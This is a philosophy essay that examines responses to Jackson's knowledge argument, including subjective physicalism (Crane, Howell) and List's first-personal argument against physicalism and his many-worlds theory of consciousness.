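If neutral elements are not physical, neutral monism is incompatible with physicalism. It need not include irreducible phenomenal facts, since it may explain every experience in terms of elements that are not experiences. It would then fall outside both options, as the imaginary world of entelechies does, but it is a theory that people seriously hold. On the object-based conception, however, whatever rocks consist of is physical, so neutral monists would be physicalists even if they reject the label.

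All these views have to explain how the basic elements combine into experiences like ours. Panpsychists have to explain why a brain full of electrons with tiny experiences should have a single large one. If a hundred people in a hall each feel cold, it does not follow that the hall or the crowd is a further subject that feels anything. William James made this point about groups of minds in general. Panprotopsychists and neutral monists do not have to combine subjects, since their elements are not subjects, but they have to get experience from elements that have none. It seems possible for any arrangement of such elements to exist without anyone feeling anything, which is the same objection physicalists faced about neurons.

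Pereboom, following Leibniz, suggests that introspection may not reveal what our experiences consist of. A taste can seem simple even if it is a mixture of sweet, sour, salty, bitter and umami, and the blueness of an experience might likewise have parts we don't notice. This is a good reason not to reject combination just because experiences seem simple. But it does not explain how combination works, and the ingredients in the example are already tastes. Chalmers thinks that a reasonable solution to the combination problem would immediately make Russellian monism the most promising answer to the mind-body problem, but many philosophers regard the combination problem as unsolved.

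## Subjective physicalism

Panprotopsychists need a property of matter that no lesson could convey, and nobody has described one. Subjective physicalists think no further property is needed. They hold that everything is physical, and that seeing red is a physical state that a person can fully understand only by being in it. If they are right, D2 is false as a claim about understanding, because a fact can be physical even if no third-person description lets anyone fully grasp it.

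### Crane's route

Crane arrives at this view by asking what kind of claim physicalism is. In the early 1930s, Carnap treated it as a claim about language, that every sentence can be translated into the language of physics. A physicalist of that kind has to accept D2, since anyone could learn the translation of a sentence about the taste of lemons. But Crane, in *The knowledge argument is an argument about knowledge*, points out that physicalists now say instead that all objects, events or properties are physical, or that physical reality determines everything else. These are claims about what exists, and how people can find out about it is a separate question.

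Crane therefore accepts that Mary learns a fact when she leaves her room, and that "book-learning" could not have given it to her. He is not a physicalist himself, but he thinks physicalists can agree with all of this at no cost. To show what else a dualist would need, he examines a version of the knowledge argument by Howard Robinson, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Mary knows every fact about colour vision that the vocabulary of physical science can express.
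2. She does not know the phenomenal nature of colour (what it is like to see it).
3. So the vocabulary of physical science cannot express that nature.
4. The vocabulary of physical science can express the nature of any physical thing, state or property.
5. So the phenomenal nature of colour is not physical.

Crane thinks step 4 is harmless if it means only that science can express something about the nature of every physical thing. But then an experience could be a brain state whose nature science expresses only in part, and step 5 does not follow. Robinson needs the stronger claim that science can express the *entire* nature of any physical thing, which physicalists do not have to believe.

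Crane seems right about this, and his point also applies to D2, which depends on the same word "entire". A dualist could replace Robinson's assumption with Goff's assumption that attending to an experience reveals *its* entire nature. But according to Crane, Goff accepts that the story of Mary cannot establish this.

It is less clear what kind of knowledge Mary gains. Crane once compared it to a shopper's discovery that he is the person spilling sugar in the supermarket. He now thinks the comparison fails, because a demon who knew everything from the outside would know which truth the shopper had discovered, but a demon who had never seen red would still be missing something when Mary said "Red looks like this". Crane leaves it to epistemologists to say what that is.

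### Howell's two versions

Howell (2009), in *The Ontology of Subjective Physicalism*, distinguishes two forms the view can take:

- **Inclusive** subjective physicalism holds that a completed physics would describe every property there is. Some of those properties, however, are ones that nobody can fully grasp from the descriptions alone.
- **Exclusive** subjective physicalism holds that some physical properties would not appear in a completed physics at all. People can grasp them only by having experiences.

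On the inclusive version, completed physics includes the property people have when they see red, but Mary cannot learn everything about that property from physics. On the exclusive version, completed physics omits the property altogether. Both versions are incompatible with D2 as a claim about understanding. The exclusive version is also incompatible with the much weaker claim that physics can at least mention every physical property.

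Howell has defended both versions, but in 2009 he preferred the inclusive one. Defenders of the exclusive version must explain why a property that physics omits should count as physical. In an earlier paper, Howell had proposed that a physical property is one that gives things only spatio-temporal powers in the actual world and consists entirely in those powers. Kıymaz (2019), in *Subjective Physicalism as a Response to the Knowledge Argument*, objects that this makes phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, non-physical merely because it does not exist. His more serious objection is that if a property consists entirely in such powers, there seems to be no reason for a completed physics to omit it.

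This objection looks decisive against that definition, but Howell can fall back on his 2009 account, on which a property is physical in the broad sense if it supervenes on basic properties that are not mental. A property that physics omits can meet that condition. But the exclusive version is then hard to distinguish from the view that irreducible phenomenal facts supervene on physical ones, which most people would say rejects D3. Whether the exclusive version rejects D2 or D3 depends on whether we use "physical" broadly or narrowly.

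### The Dualist's Dilemma

The inclusive version faces a different objection, which Howell calls the Dualist's Dilemma. If Mary encounters properties on her release that she had never grasped before, then property dualism is true, meaning that people have non-physical properties even if they are made only of physical stuff. If she does not, then she had already grasped everything there is to grasp from physical descriptions.

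Howell doubts both conditionals. Any new properties Mary encounters might be physical, as the exclusive version claims. And even if she encounters none, she may not have fully grasped the old ones.

The dualist will say that this makes Mary's discovery trivial. If she has only found another route to a property she already knew about, her discovery is like studying the same physics again in Russian. Howell replies that some ways of knowing matter much more than others. People first come to know their experiences by having them, and usually identify them that way. This way of knowing is also connected to how people think of themselves, since we can perhaps conceive of zombies but cannot conceive of being one. Someone who lacked it would be missing a great deal, even with a complete list of the world's properties.

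That explains why Mary's discovery is important to her, but not how a property can reveal something new to her without having a further property she had not encountered. The presentation argument is meant to prove that this is impossible.

### One property or three?

The argument goes back to J. J. C. Smart's 1959 defence of the theory that sensations are brain processes, which discussed an objection that Smart thought he had first heard from Max Black. Block, in *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*, regards the objection as one of the major arguments for dualism and says that Stephen White has done more than anyone to sharpen it.

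When astronomers discovered that Hesperus is Phosphorus, their count of planets fell by one, and they could explain the earlier mistake by two properties of Venus, appearing in the evening and appearing in the morning.

Suppose scientists announce that the painfulness of pain is a certain brain property, B. People had thought these were two properties. If we explain their mistake in the same way, we have to say that B has two properties, one by which neuroscientists know it and another by which the person in pain knows it. We then have three properties instead of one. Worse, the property by which the person in pain knows B seems to be the sort of felt quality that physicalists were trying to identify with something in the brain.

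Howell points out that this reasoning is not specific to pain. It would raise a problem for any informative identification of one property with another, which is a reason to suspect it. He traces the problem to an assumption about when properties are distinct. An *intensionalist* about properties holds that F and G are different properties whenever reasoning alone cannot show that the concepts of F and G necessarily apply to the same things. An *extensionalist* holds that the number of properties does not depend on how anyone can think about them. One extensionalist view distinguishes properties by the causal powers they give to the things that have them.

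An intensionalist has to accept the presentation argument that, because no reasoning connects the concept of painfulness with the concept of B, there must be two properties somewhere. An extensionalist can say that people can think of a single property in two ways, and that this is a fact about the thinkers, not about how many properties there are.

One of Howell's two reasons for preferring extensionalism is that concepts belong to psychology, and it would be odd if the features of the world depended on them. An intensionalist might answer that our concepts pick out properties that exist independently of them. But then it would be a remarkable coincidence that two unconnected concepts *never* pick out the same property.

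Howell's other reason is that whether one thing causes another does not seem to depend on how we classify them. So properties that we can distinguish without mentioning anyone's concepts should be enough to explain everything that happens, and any extra properties that the intensionalist recognises would cause nothing. Howell thinks this is why qualia, as dualists conceive of them, are always at risk of having no effects.

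A dualist can reasonably answer that painfulness differs from B as mass differs from charge, regardless of what anyone thinks, and that the gap between our concepts is only good evidence of the difference. Howell would reply that such a property has no effects, which suggests that the evidence has misled the dualist. McClelland (2013), reviewing Howell's later book in *Review of Consciousness and the limits of objectivity*, doubts that Howell is entitled to this reply, because the usual argument that non-physical properties would have no effects rests on disputable claims about causation.

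The presentation argument is meant to show that physicalists cannot identify painfulness with B, but it succeeds only if they accept a principle about properties that they have good reason to reject. Howell can therefore answer it without proving that the two are one property, which he has not done.

### Possible worlds

Howell thinks the zombie argument depends on a similar principle about possible worlds. An intensionalist about worlds holds that there is a possible world for every complete scenario someone can consistently conceive. An extensionalist holds that what is possible doesn't depend on what we can conceive, so some consistent scenarios may describe no possible world.

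The two kinds of intensionalism go together. Howell argues, in effect, that anyone who rejects the principle about properties has to reject the one about worlds:

1. Suppose that F and G necessarily belong to the same things, although no reasoning about our concepts could show this.
2. Then someone can consistently conceive of a world in which something is F but not G.
3. If there is a possible world for everything we can consistently conceive, something could be F without being G.
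4. This contradicts the supposition.

If F is brain property B and G is painfulness, the world in step 2 contains something very like a zombie. We can't tell from the derivation which side is right, since Chalmers could run it backwards and conclude that there are no such properties as F and G. But it does show that a physicalist who gives Howell's answer to the presentation argument already has an answer to the zombie argument.

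Howell also argues that intensionalism about worlds refutes itself. Its principle that everything conceivable is possible is supposed to be a necessary truth. But it seems conceivable that the principle is false. If so, the principle implies that it could have been false, which means it is not a necessary truth.

Supporters of the principle can reply that only an *ideal* reasoner's conceptions count. A poor mathematician can suppose that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, and nobody concludes that it could have been false. Howell asks what makes a reasoner ideal. If an ideal reasoner is one who never mistakes an impossibility for a possibility, then we can't know that zombies are ideally conceivable until we know that they are possible, and the zombie argument is circular. If an ideal reasoner is one who follows some definite method perfectly, such as deduction, we need to know why the method's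 results should always match possibilities that exist independently of it.

The charge of circularity is convincing. The demand for an explanation is weaker, because a principle may be true even if nobody can say why. Howell holds that conceivability is a good but fallible guide to possibility. He argues that we should suspect it has misled us when it leads us to believe in properties that have no effects, and he thinks this happens when we conceive of zombies. His answer to the zombie argument therefore relies on the same claims about causation that McClelland questions.

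This treatment of possibility also gives Howell a reply to Lewis, who thought that Mary could not rule out any possibility on her release unless physicalism was false. Howell agrees that she rules out some "scenarios" that had seemed consistent with her lessons. But on his view, although she could conceive of these scenarios, none of them was a way the world could have been.

### The halves of an atom

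Howell holds that when Mary sees red, she grasps an *aspect* of a property she already knew about. An aspect is part of a property's nature but is not itself a property.

Howell compares this to ancient atomism. Atomists held that atoms take up space but have no parts. Critics objected that anything that takes up space has a front half and a back half. The atomists answered that the mind can distinguish the two halves, but nothing could ever separate them. A list of what exists that includes the atom does not need to add its halves. On Howell's view, the felt aspect of a brain property is similarly inseparable from its physical aspect. This inseparability is also meant to solve the problem of causation. We cannot ask whether a person in pain would have cried out without the painfulness, because removing the painfulness would remove the brain property that caused the cry.

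Kıymaz argues that the comparison fails because an atom's halves exist only in the mind, whereas the felt aspect is supposed to belong to the brain property whether or not anyone thinks about it. This seems unfair, since Howell explicitly says that atoms really do have halves. Kıymaz's other point is better. Nobody who knows about an atom is surprised to discover that it has a front half, because anyone could work that out, whereas Mary could not work out what red looks like. The comparison shows how a thing can have features that are not further things, but not how such a feature could be hidden from someone who knows the whole physical description.

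### Ismael and Rovelli on knowledge as a physical state

The philosopher Jenann Ismael and the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2025) have a simpler explanation of why the feature is hidden. In *A response to Mary*, they argue that people find Jackson's argument compelling because they think of knowledge as something outside the physical world. If physicalism is true, knowing something is a physical state. For Mary to know whether Robert is in China or India, for example, something in her brain has to differ between the two cases.

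Mary is in "K-states" when she knows what happens in other people's brains when they see red, and in "R-states" once she has seen red herself. There is no reason to expect a K-state to be an R-state. Similarly, a computer can detect perfectly whether other computers are broken without being broken itself. On this view, physicalism predicts that some knowledge is unavailable from the outside, because nobody gets into a state by learning about it.

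They illustrate this with small robots in a room with a red spot on the floor. When a robot reaches the spot, a bulb on its head lights up and stays lit. Each robot's memory records the positions of all the robots and the state of all their bulbs, including its own. By definition, a robot "knows" a physical fact if we could learn that fact by reading its memory, and it "knows what it is like" to be on the spot if it has been there. One robot, also called Mary, can know every relevant physical fact before she reaches the spot. When she gets there, she comes to know what it is like, and nothing non-physical has happened.

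The example shows that the story of Mary is consistent with physicalism if knowing what an experience is like is just being in, or having been in, a certain state. But that definition of knowing guarantees the result. A lit bulb is not knowledge of anything, and a broken computer does not know what it is like to be broken. Howell's doctor, whose pancreas enters a state that he has studied in his patients, learns nothing from being in it. Physicalism predicts that being in a state is different from knowing about it, but not that a person will *learn* something by being in it, which is what needs explaining in Mary's case.

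Ismael and Rovelli answer that anyone who insists that knowing what red is like is something "over and above" being in a physical state has assumed that physicalism is false. This is fair as a reply to a dualist, and they say they are defending physicalism only against Jackson's argument. But a physicalist can also ask which physical states amount to knowledge, and why seeing red produces such a state when a change in the pancreas does not.

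They also leave it unclear what the human Mary lacks. They deny that she knew everything physical about vision, since she had not yet entered an R-state. This resembles Moran's view that she was missing some physical facts. Yet the robot knows all the relevant physical facts and gains only another kind of knowledge, which is closer to Howell's inclusive version.

### Is this dualism under another name?

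Howell admits that his "closest friend" may be the property dualist. They agree that there is something it is like to be in certain states, that people can fully grasp this only by being in them, and that sciences like physics leave it out. They disagree about whether all three claims are compatible with physicalism.

The difference is substantive. A typical property dualist believes that a brain exactly like Ann's could exist without her experience of the lemon, while Howell thinks this is impossible. But some dualists hold that God necessarily gives each kind of brain its experiences, and they would agree with Howell that such a brain is impossible. To distinguish his view from theirs, he has to say that the felt aspect is part of what the brain property *is*, and not merely something that always comes with it.

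Kıymaz doubts that Howell can say this and remain a physicalist. Howell writes that the subjective aspect cannot exist without "the physical aspect and vice versa". If the physical side is also just an aspect, the underlying property seems to be neither physical nor mental in itself. That is the dual-aspect theory, which philosophers usually contrast with physicalism. Howell could avoid this by saying that the underlying property is the one physics describes, and that "physical aspect" only refers to what the description conveys.

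Kıymaz also asks why some properties have felt aspects and others, such as the property of being an electron, do not. Perhaps some further feature, such as a certain kind of complexity, explains the difference. Mary could read about that feature in her room without being able to tell that it makes the difference. If nothing explains it, we have to accept as a brute fact that felt aspects regularly accompany certain kinds of brain activity. Howell concedes that he has no full explanation, but says that dualists can't explain why only certain states come with qualia either. That is true, but it means his view has no advantage over dualism on this point, and physicalists usually hope for one.

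In *Consciousness and the Limits of Objectivity* (2013), Howell defines basic physical properties as those we can describe exhaustively by what they imply about how things are distributed in space and time. Richard Brown's review of the book wonders whether the base properties can meet this condition if the description leaves out an aspect essential to them. Howell can answer that the condition applies only to basic properties, and that seeing red is not one. But then he has to accept that properties with no felt aspect, arranged in the right way, make up a property that has one, and that no third-person description could show why.

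Howell prefers his view to dualism mainly because it lets experiences have effects. Both reviewers point out that Russellian monists claim the same advantage. Howell thinks their view does not have it, but *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, a 2019 reply to him, argues that one of his objections rests on misunderstandings of their view. If Russellian monists can meet his objections, this advantage is a reason to reject older kinds of dualism but not a reason to prefer subjective physicalism to Russellian monism.

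Crane avoids many of these difficulties by claiming less. He allows that experiences have aspects that science cannot convey, provided that we understand this as a point about knowledge. Nobody can know what an experience of red is like without having had one, and he thinks this follows from the nature of such experiences. A physicalist can accept this view, but so can a dualist, so it gives nobody a reason to become a physicalist.

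### How it differs from the phenomenal concept strategy

Subjective physicalism resembles the phenomenal concept strategy in holding that Mary comes to know an old property in a new way. Howell accepts that his view belongs to the same family, since he thinks the physical facts necessitate facts about experience that nobody could deduce from them. He also accepts that people have phenomenal concepts, but he denies that these concepts explain why experience is puzzling.

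His reason is that experience seems to come before phenomenal concepts. A newborn can presumably be in pain before it has any concept of pain. If experiences can occur without phenomenal concepts, then even before anyone had the concepts, there was something that objective descriptions could not fully capture. If experiences require phenomenal concepts, the concepts are part of the experience, and objective descriptions cannot fully capture them either.

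Supporters of the strategy can reply that they wanted to explain why people find a gap between experiences and brain processes, not to explain experience itself, and a baby doesn't find any gap. This seems a good reply. Howell's criticism applies only to people who expect phenomenal concepts to explain more. He himself offers less, because he treats it as simply a fact that there is something it is like to be in certain physical states. McClelland notes that Howell relies on acquaintance but leaves it unexplained, and suspects that the mystery of consciousness may just be the mystery of how matter without feeling could give rise to acquaintance.

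Subjective physicalism has the advantage of not needing a special theory of concepts. Crane is sceptical about phenomenal concepts and thinks Mary could express her discovery with the ordinary word "that", which she already used in her room. If Ball and Tye are right that there are no phenomenal concepts, the phenomenal concept strategy fails, but Crane can still say that some knowledge requires experience.

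Brown's objection instead gives concepts a larger role. He has a strong intuition that once Mary has seen red and acquired the relevant concepts, she could deduce the phenomenal facts from the physical ones. Nobody expects her to deduce that water is H2O without the concept of water, so it would be unfair to expect her to deduce facts about red without the concept of red. If Brown is right, physical theory is complete, and Mary merely lacked a concept needed to state one of its consequences. Marianna's case makes this look doubtful, although Brown could reply, in the spirit of Stoljar, that we do not know what she could deduce from a completed science.

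### How much does the view concede?

List describes subjective physicalism as dividing physical facts into those people can learn from books and those they cannot. He thinks the view "clearly goes beyond the conventional physicalist ontology", and that anyone who accepts it has conceded at least a core part of the case against conventional physicalism.

This description suits Howell's exclusive version, which includes properties that would never appear in a completed physics, but it does not quite suit Crane's view. Crane says that what Mary learns is not a physical fact in the knowledge argument's sense of "physical", and that this need not trouble physicalists, because the fact concerns only things and properties they already believe in. Crane therefore adds nothing to the physicalist's ontology, or list of what exists. Howell's inclusive version adds nothing either, unless aspects belong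 on the list, and he has argued that they don't.

List has a stronger case if conventional physicalism includes an ambition for science as well as an ontology. Many physicalists have hoped that the sciences would one day describe experience as completely as they describe digestion. Subjective physicalists have given up that hope and accepted D4 as a claim about understanding. Brown thinks this matters because consciousness might then be the only thing that science could not fully incorporate into its objective picture of the world, and admitting this would give "aid and comfort to the dualist" even if we still called consciousness physical.

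Howell replies that the gap comes from the nature of objective theories, and suggests that it might be no more mysterious than our inability to analyse a poem using only mathematics. This comparison understates the problem a little, because mathematicians never set out to explain poems, whereas physicalists have usually based their confidence on how much of the world the sciences have explained. Learning that experience is an exception removes some of that support for physicalism, but it doesn't weaken the reason Crane recommends, which is that physical events seem to have only physical causes.

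## Facts that hold only from a point of view

Subjective physicalists hold that a fact people can learn only through experience is still a fact for everybody. A more radical suggestion is that some facts hold only from Ann's point of view. If so, there may be no single totality of facts for D1 to divide into physical and non-physical.

### Knowing everything except who you are

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each circuit, and Perry eventually realised that he was the shopper he was looking for. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess, but he stopped and looked in his own trolley because of a new belief, which he could express only by using "I".

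List (2022), in *The many-worlds theory of consciousness*, borrows a more extreme example from David Lewis. Two gods live in the same world and know every impersonal truth about it, including that one god lives on mountain A and the other on mountain B. They still lack some knowledge, because "neither one knows which of the two he is".

Nagel had made a similar point about himself in 1965. Suppose someone describes the whole world without indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "now" whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. The description includes Thomas Nagel and everything he thinks and feels. But he cannot work out from it which person he is, so it seems to omit what he called "the fact that I am Thomas Nagel".

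Philosophers represent this kind of knowledge with centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world paired with a position in it, like a map with a dot marked "you are here". Suppose that Ann and Ben are the only people, and that one of them is tasting a lemon and the other honey. In world w1 Ann has the lemon, and in world w2 Ben has it. Each world contains two positions, so there are four centred worlds:

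| Centred world | "Ann is tasting a lemon" | "I am tasting a lemon" |
|---|---|---|
| w1, Ann's position | true | true |
| w1, Ben's position | true | false |
| w2, Ann's position | false | false |
| w2, Ben's position | false | true |

A reader who learns from a complete impersonal description that w1 is the real world can cross out the last two rows, but she cannot tell from the description which of the first two is hers. The sentence about Ann has the same truth value in both of those rows, but the sentence with "I" does not. So what the "I" sentence expresses does not supervene on the impersonal facts.

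A belief about where one is may not express a further *fact*. Lewis, a physicalist, used centred worlds to represent what people believe. On his account, a god who believes he is on mountain A ascribes to himself the property of being on mountain A. The world does not have to contain anything extra for this belief to be true.

The standard reply to Nagel is that when Ann says "I am tasting a lemon", she states the same fact that Ben states with "Ann is tasting a lemon", but represents it differently. David Kaplan's theory of indexicals supports this, since it implies that, given a speaker and a time, an indexical sentence expresses an ordinary impersonal proposition. Perry was already the one spilling the sugar before he realized it, and the realization only changed what he did next.

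### List's first-personal argument

List rejects the standard reply. He thinks that Ann's tasting a lemon and *my* tasting a lemon are different facts, even if I am Ann, and he uses such facts to argue against physicalism:

1. Some facts about subjective experience are first-personal and indexical.
2. Physical facts, as people conventionally understand them, are third-personal and non-indexical.
3. The first-personal and indexical facts could differ while all the third-personal and non-indexical facts stayed the same.
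4. Therefore, some facts about subjective experience do not supervene on the physical facts, and physicalism is false.

List defends the first premise by starting from facts about his experience that seem undeniable to him, such as that he sees his computer and hears some noise outside. (Illusionists would describe these facts differently, and he grants that his argument assumes they are wrong.) He then argues that such facts are first-personal because an experience is always an experience for someone. He answers the standard reply by quoting Chalmers, who says that we can easily explain why David Chalmers speaks truly when he says "I am David Chalmers", but that this leaves out the indexical fact, and "it is the world as I find it that needs explanation".

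List's case for the second premise is historical. Astronomers stopped placing first the earth and then the sun at the centre of the universe, and physicists now look for descriptions that favour no position. Robert Nozick similarly defined objective facts as those that stay the same under permissible changes of reference frame. List acknowledges exceptions, such as theories on which the present moment is special and some interpretations of quantum mechanics, but he does not think they represent conventional physics.

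The example of Lewis's gods and the table of centred worlds support the third premise. List considers this premise the least controversial of the three, at least for anyone who accepts that there are first-personal facts.

The type-B materialist's reply to Jackson and Chalmers does not work against this argument, because the third premise is not about what anyone can deduce. If there are first-personal facts, the same impersonal facts are compatible with different first-personal facts. The argument therefore needs neither D2 nor D4.

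The argument therefore depends heavily on its first premise. List notes that it can also use indexical facts that are not first-personal, such as the fact that it is now 2024. But then it would refute physicalism without mentioning minds. A complete timeless description of a world containing only rocks and a clock would include the clock's reading at every moment, but not which moment is now. Few people would conclude that such a world is not purely physical. Chalmers and Jackson added a "you are here" marker to the physical truths in their discussion of water, and did not treat the need for one as a refutation of physicalism. A physicalist can reasonably say that physicalism is about what the world contains, not about which part of it is me. To answer this, List needs first-personal facts to be more than markers.

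### Why standard dualism would fall too

Chalmers compares his dualism to James Clerk Maxwell's theory, which added electromagnetic fields to the things physicists already recognised. Chalmers wants to add phenomenal properties in the same way. List argues that the longer inventory is still third-personal. It records that Ann has one phenomenal property and Ben another, but not which of them is me. Russellian and neutral monists also offer such inventories, so the argument applies to them too.

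Such theories leave open what Benj Hellie calls the "vertiginous question" of why, of all the subjects there are, this one is *me*, the one whose pains I feel. A dualist may answer that this is a brute fact and that nobody should expect an explanation. List accepts that there may be no explanation, but he objects that a third-personal theory has no room for the fact, even as a brute one. Nagel pointed out in 1965 that souls would not help, because we can ask what makes a soul's states mine just as we can ask what makes a body's states mine.

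If List is right, showing that some fact is not physical would not be enough to vindicate Chalmers. Nor can anyone use his argument to choose between physicalism and standard dualism, since it counts against both.

### Does Mary lack only a position?

Mary's ignorance differs from that of Lewis's gods. She knows who she is, where she is and what time it is. Telling a god that he is the one on mountain A would cure his ignorance, whereas lessons do not cure Mary's. Someone could also lack what the gods lack but have what Mary lacks. For example, a woman who wakes up in a field of poppies with amnesia may know what red looks like without knowing who she is. If the two kinds of ignorance were alike, physicalists could treat Mary's as harmless, and List could treat it as another example of a first-personal fact.

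Chalmers considers indexical facts "thin" compared with facts about consciousness. In a passage that List quotes, he says that perfect indexical knowledge would not improve Mary's knowledge of red experiences "in the slightest". Howell likewise considers his subjective physicalism only superficially similar to indexical views. Crane gave up comparing Mary with Perry's shopper.

List agrees that specifying a position in the world is not enough. He instead pairs the world with a "locus of subjectivity", which includes whatever is needed to fix everything that a subject experiences. He calls the result a *first-personally centred world*.

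This makes the centres rich enough to include what red is like, but it weakens the support from the example of the gods. That example shows that an impersonal description does not tell me which subject I am, but it does not establish that the description still leaves open how my lemon tastes once I know I am Ann. A physicalist thinks the physical facts settle how it tastes to Ann, so adding "I am Ann" settles how it tastes to me. To refute the physicalist, List would have to appeal to Mary or to zombies, and he had hoped to avoid the stalemate over those arguments. He says only that we should not assume that a thin centre is enough.

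His best answer is that we cannot separate the felt quality of an experience from its being someone's. He quotes Dan Zahavi, who says that what an experience is like is always what it is like *for me*. That seems true, but Ann's experience is also like something for her, and this can be an impersonal fact about Ann.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

Suppose there are nevertheless first-personal facts in List's strong sense. The next problem is to fit everyone's into one reality. List (2024), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, argues that the following claims are each plausible but jointly inconsistent:

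- **First-person realism:** every conscious subject has first-personal facts of its own.
- **Non-solipsism:** I am not the only conscious subject.
- **Non-fragmentation:** all the facts that hold in a given world can hold together.
- **One world:** reality consists of one world, not many.

Let X be Ann's complete conscious state at noon, including everything she sees, tastes and feels, and let Y be Ben's.

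1. Ann and Ben are both real, by non-solipsism.
2. So there is a first-personal fact that I am in state X (Ann's) and a first-personal fact that I am in state Y (Ben's), by first-person realism.
3. Nobody can be in two different complete conscious states at once, so no point of view exists from which both facts hold. They cannot hold together.
4. If both belong to one world, that world contains facts that cannot hold together, and non-fragmentation is false.
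5. If they belong to different worlds, the claim that there is only one world is false.

"Ann is in state X" and "Ben is in state Y" are compatible, but this does not help, because both are third-personal facts that hold from everyone's point of view.

An anonymous reviewer objected that List had tacitly made an extra assumption. Realism about chairs does not imply that facts about chairs are irreducible to other facts. Similarly, someone could believe in first-personal facts but hold that my being in state X reduces to Ann's being in state X. The conflict would then disappear. List replies that irreducibility follows from the nature of first-personal facts. They change when we move from one subject's point of view to another's, while third-personal facts do not. First-personal facts therefore cannot supervene on third-personal facts, as reduction would require.

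The second part of the objection is that non-fragmentation may require only that two weaker facts be compatible: that there is a perspective from which "I am in state X" is true, and that there is another from which "I am in state Y" is true. These facts are compatible, but List points out that they are also third-personal, because Ben can agree that both perspectives exist. I could not work out which perspective is mine even from a complete list of such facts.

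List's answers show that the four claims are inconsistent on his reading of first-person realism, but they also make it harder to see why we should accept first-person realism on that reading. A parallel argument can be made about places. Suppose someone in Munich says "It is raining here" while someone in London says "It is not raining here". If each place had its own irreducible "here-facts", we would have to conclude that the world is incoherent or that Munich and London are in different worlds. We would rather say that there are no such facts, only facts about the weather in Munich and London. Most philosophers want to treat "I" in the same way. List concedes that the inconsistency should make us reconsider how plausible each claim is, and that rejecting first-person realism is one legitimate way out. Physicalists and standard dualists both reject it.

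We need a reason to think that "I" is special if we are to resist the comparison with places. Some philosophers who adopt the other responses have tried to give one.

### Giving one subject a special status

Caspar Hare's "egocentric presentism" gives up non-solipsism. He holds that other people can be in pain in the sense that they function as people in pain do, but only his own experiences have the property of being *present*. About another person's pain he writes, "Mine is present and his is absent." He admits it is strange that, on this view, creatures lived and died for millions of years before his birth without any experience being present. The view is consistent, but anyone else persuaded by the reasoning will think that they, rather than Hare, are the special person.

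Merlo's *Subjectivism and the Mental* tries to explain how a fact could hold only from a point of view by comparing subjective facts with contingent and temporary ones. It can be simply true that it is raining, even though this is not true in every possible world or at every time. Merlo thinks that some propositions are likewise simply true without being true from every point of view. His main example is that the mental states of one individual, Giovanni (Merlo himself), are special. He writes their names in capitals, so Giovanni has PAINS and others merely have pains.

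Merlo answers the comparison with places by arguing that if his mental states seemed special only because they were *his*, his shoes and his nose should seem special in the same way. They do not, so he concludes that his mental states are distinctive in some further respect. A critic can say that shoes are a poor comparison, since nobody feels anything by owning shoes. Perhaps Ann's experiences seem special to Ann because she is the one having them, and the same is true of Ben. Merlo replies that this explains why every mental state is special *for its owner*, whereas his intuition is that his own are special without qualification. The critic can accept that he has this intuition and still doubt that it reveals a fact.

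Merlo softens the view by adding that Ben is special from Ben's own point of view. For someone to be in pain is for that person either to be in PAIN or to be in PAIN from some other point of view. So Ben really is in pain when he burns his hand, and he is right to believe that his own mental states are the special ones, even though this is false from Merlo's point of view. List tentatively reads this as a subtle way of relaxing non-solipsism. It is less solipsistic than Hare's view. But Merlo and Ben disagree about who is special and both are right, which sounds more like a disagreement about what is special *to* each of them.

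### Relative facts and fragments

Kit Fine described, without endorsing, a view called fragmentalism, on which one world contains both Ann's and Ben's first-personal facts even though they are incompatible. Reality as a whole is then incoherent, but it consists of coherent fragments, one made up of the facts from Ann's point of view and another of those from Ben's. Fine thought that anyone who believed in first-personal facts would do best to accept fragmentalism, because it is hard to believe that reality is oriented towards one person.

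Lipman (2023), in *Subjective Facts about Consciousness*, works out how facts could belong to a standpoint. He writes "@s(p)" to mean that p is the case from the standpoint of subject s, not merely that s experiences or believes p. He compares standpoints to times. If a sunflower is straight on Monday and bent on Friday, then on Monday it is straight both relative to Monday and without qualification. Similarly, when Ann looks at a rose, it appears red both relative to Ann and without qualification.

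The second fact is the controversial one. Lipman accepts it because he thinks nobody can fully understand Ann's experience just by representing that the rose appears red *relative to Ann*. To fully understand it, we have to adopt her standpoint, which means representing the rose as appearing red. He finds it odd that we would have to represent this to understand something real if there were no such fact. A supporter of the phenomenal concept strategy would find it less odd, since on that strategy understanding an experience depends on how we represent it, not on whether there is a further fact to represent.

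How far Lipman's view leads to fragments depends on when we can drop the "@". He considers three principles:

- **Unrestricted:** whatever is the case from any standpoint is the case.
- **Restricted to oneself:** whatever is the case from my own standpoint is the case.
- **Restricted to appearances:** whatever *appears* to be so from a subject's standpoint appears to be so, full stop.

If p is the case from Ann's standpoint and not-p is the case from Ben's, the unrestricted principle implies that both are the case. This is fragmentalism or something like it. Lipman is inclined to make room for this principle. The second principle avoids the contradiction by favouring one standpoint, as Hare and Merlo do.

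The third principle is the most interesting for anyone who wants a coherent world. If a rose appears red to Ann and orange to Ben, then it appears red and it appears orange. Neither fact is first-personal or about the rose's actual colour, so they do not conflict, and one world can contain both. List would probably say that this gives up first-person realism, since the facts do not determine which appearances are mine. The view would still keep phenomenal facts that hold only from certain standpoints.

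Fragmentalism proper has greater drawbacks. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so fragmentalists need rules against combining facts from different fragments. They would also have to revise the usual theories of possible worlds and probability, which assume coherence.

### Many subjective worlds

List tentatively prefers to give up the claim that there is only one world. On his many-worlds theory of consciousness, each subject has a first-personally centred world. Ann's is the pair <w, a>, where w contains all the third-personal facts and a is her locus of subjectivity. Ben's is <w, b>. The two worlds share every third-personal fact but differ in first-personal ones. There is no contradiction, because each world is coherent. The theory also avoids solipsism, since both worlds are real and Ann's is merely the one *present* for her.

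List models his account on Lewis's view that all possible worlds are real, although only one is actual for us. He reverses the usual order by treating the subjective worlds as basic. The shared, objective world is what remains when we ignore the differences between them.

Describing all these worlds together raises a difficulty for List. "Ann's world is present for Ann, and Ben's is present for Ben" is true from everyone's point of view, so by List's test it is third-personal. It does not specify which world is present for *me*, which was his objection to dualism. List can answer that this fact belongs inside one of the worlds and not in a statement about all of them. But his theory is a statement about all of them, so it leaves the fact out, and a dualist could defend the same omission in the same way.

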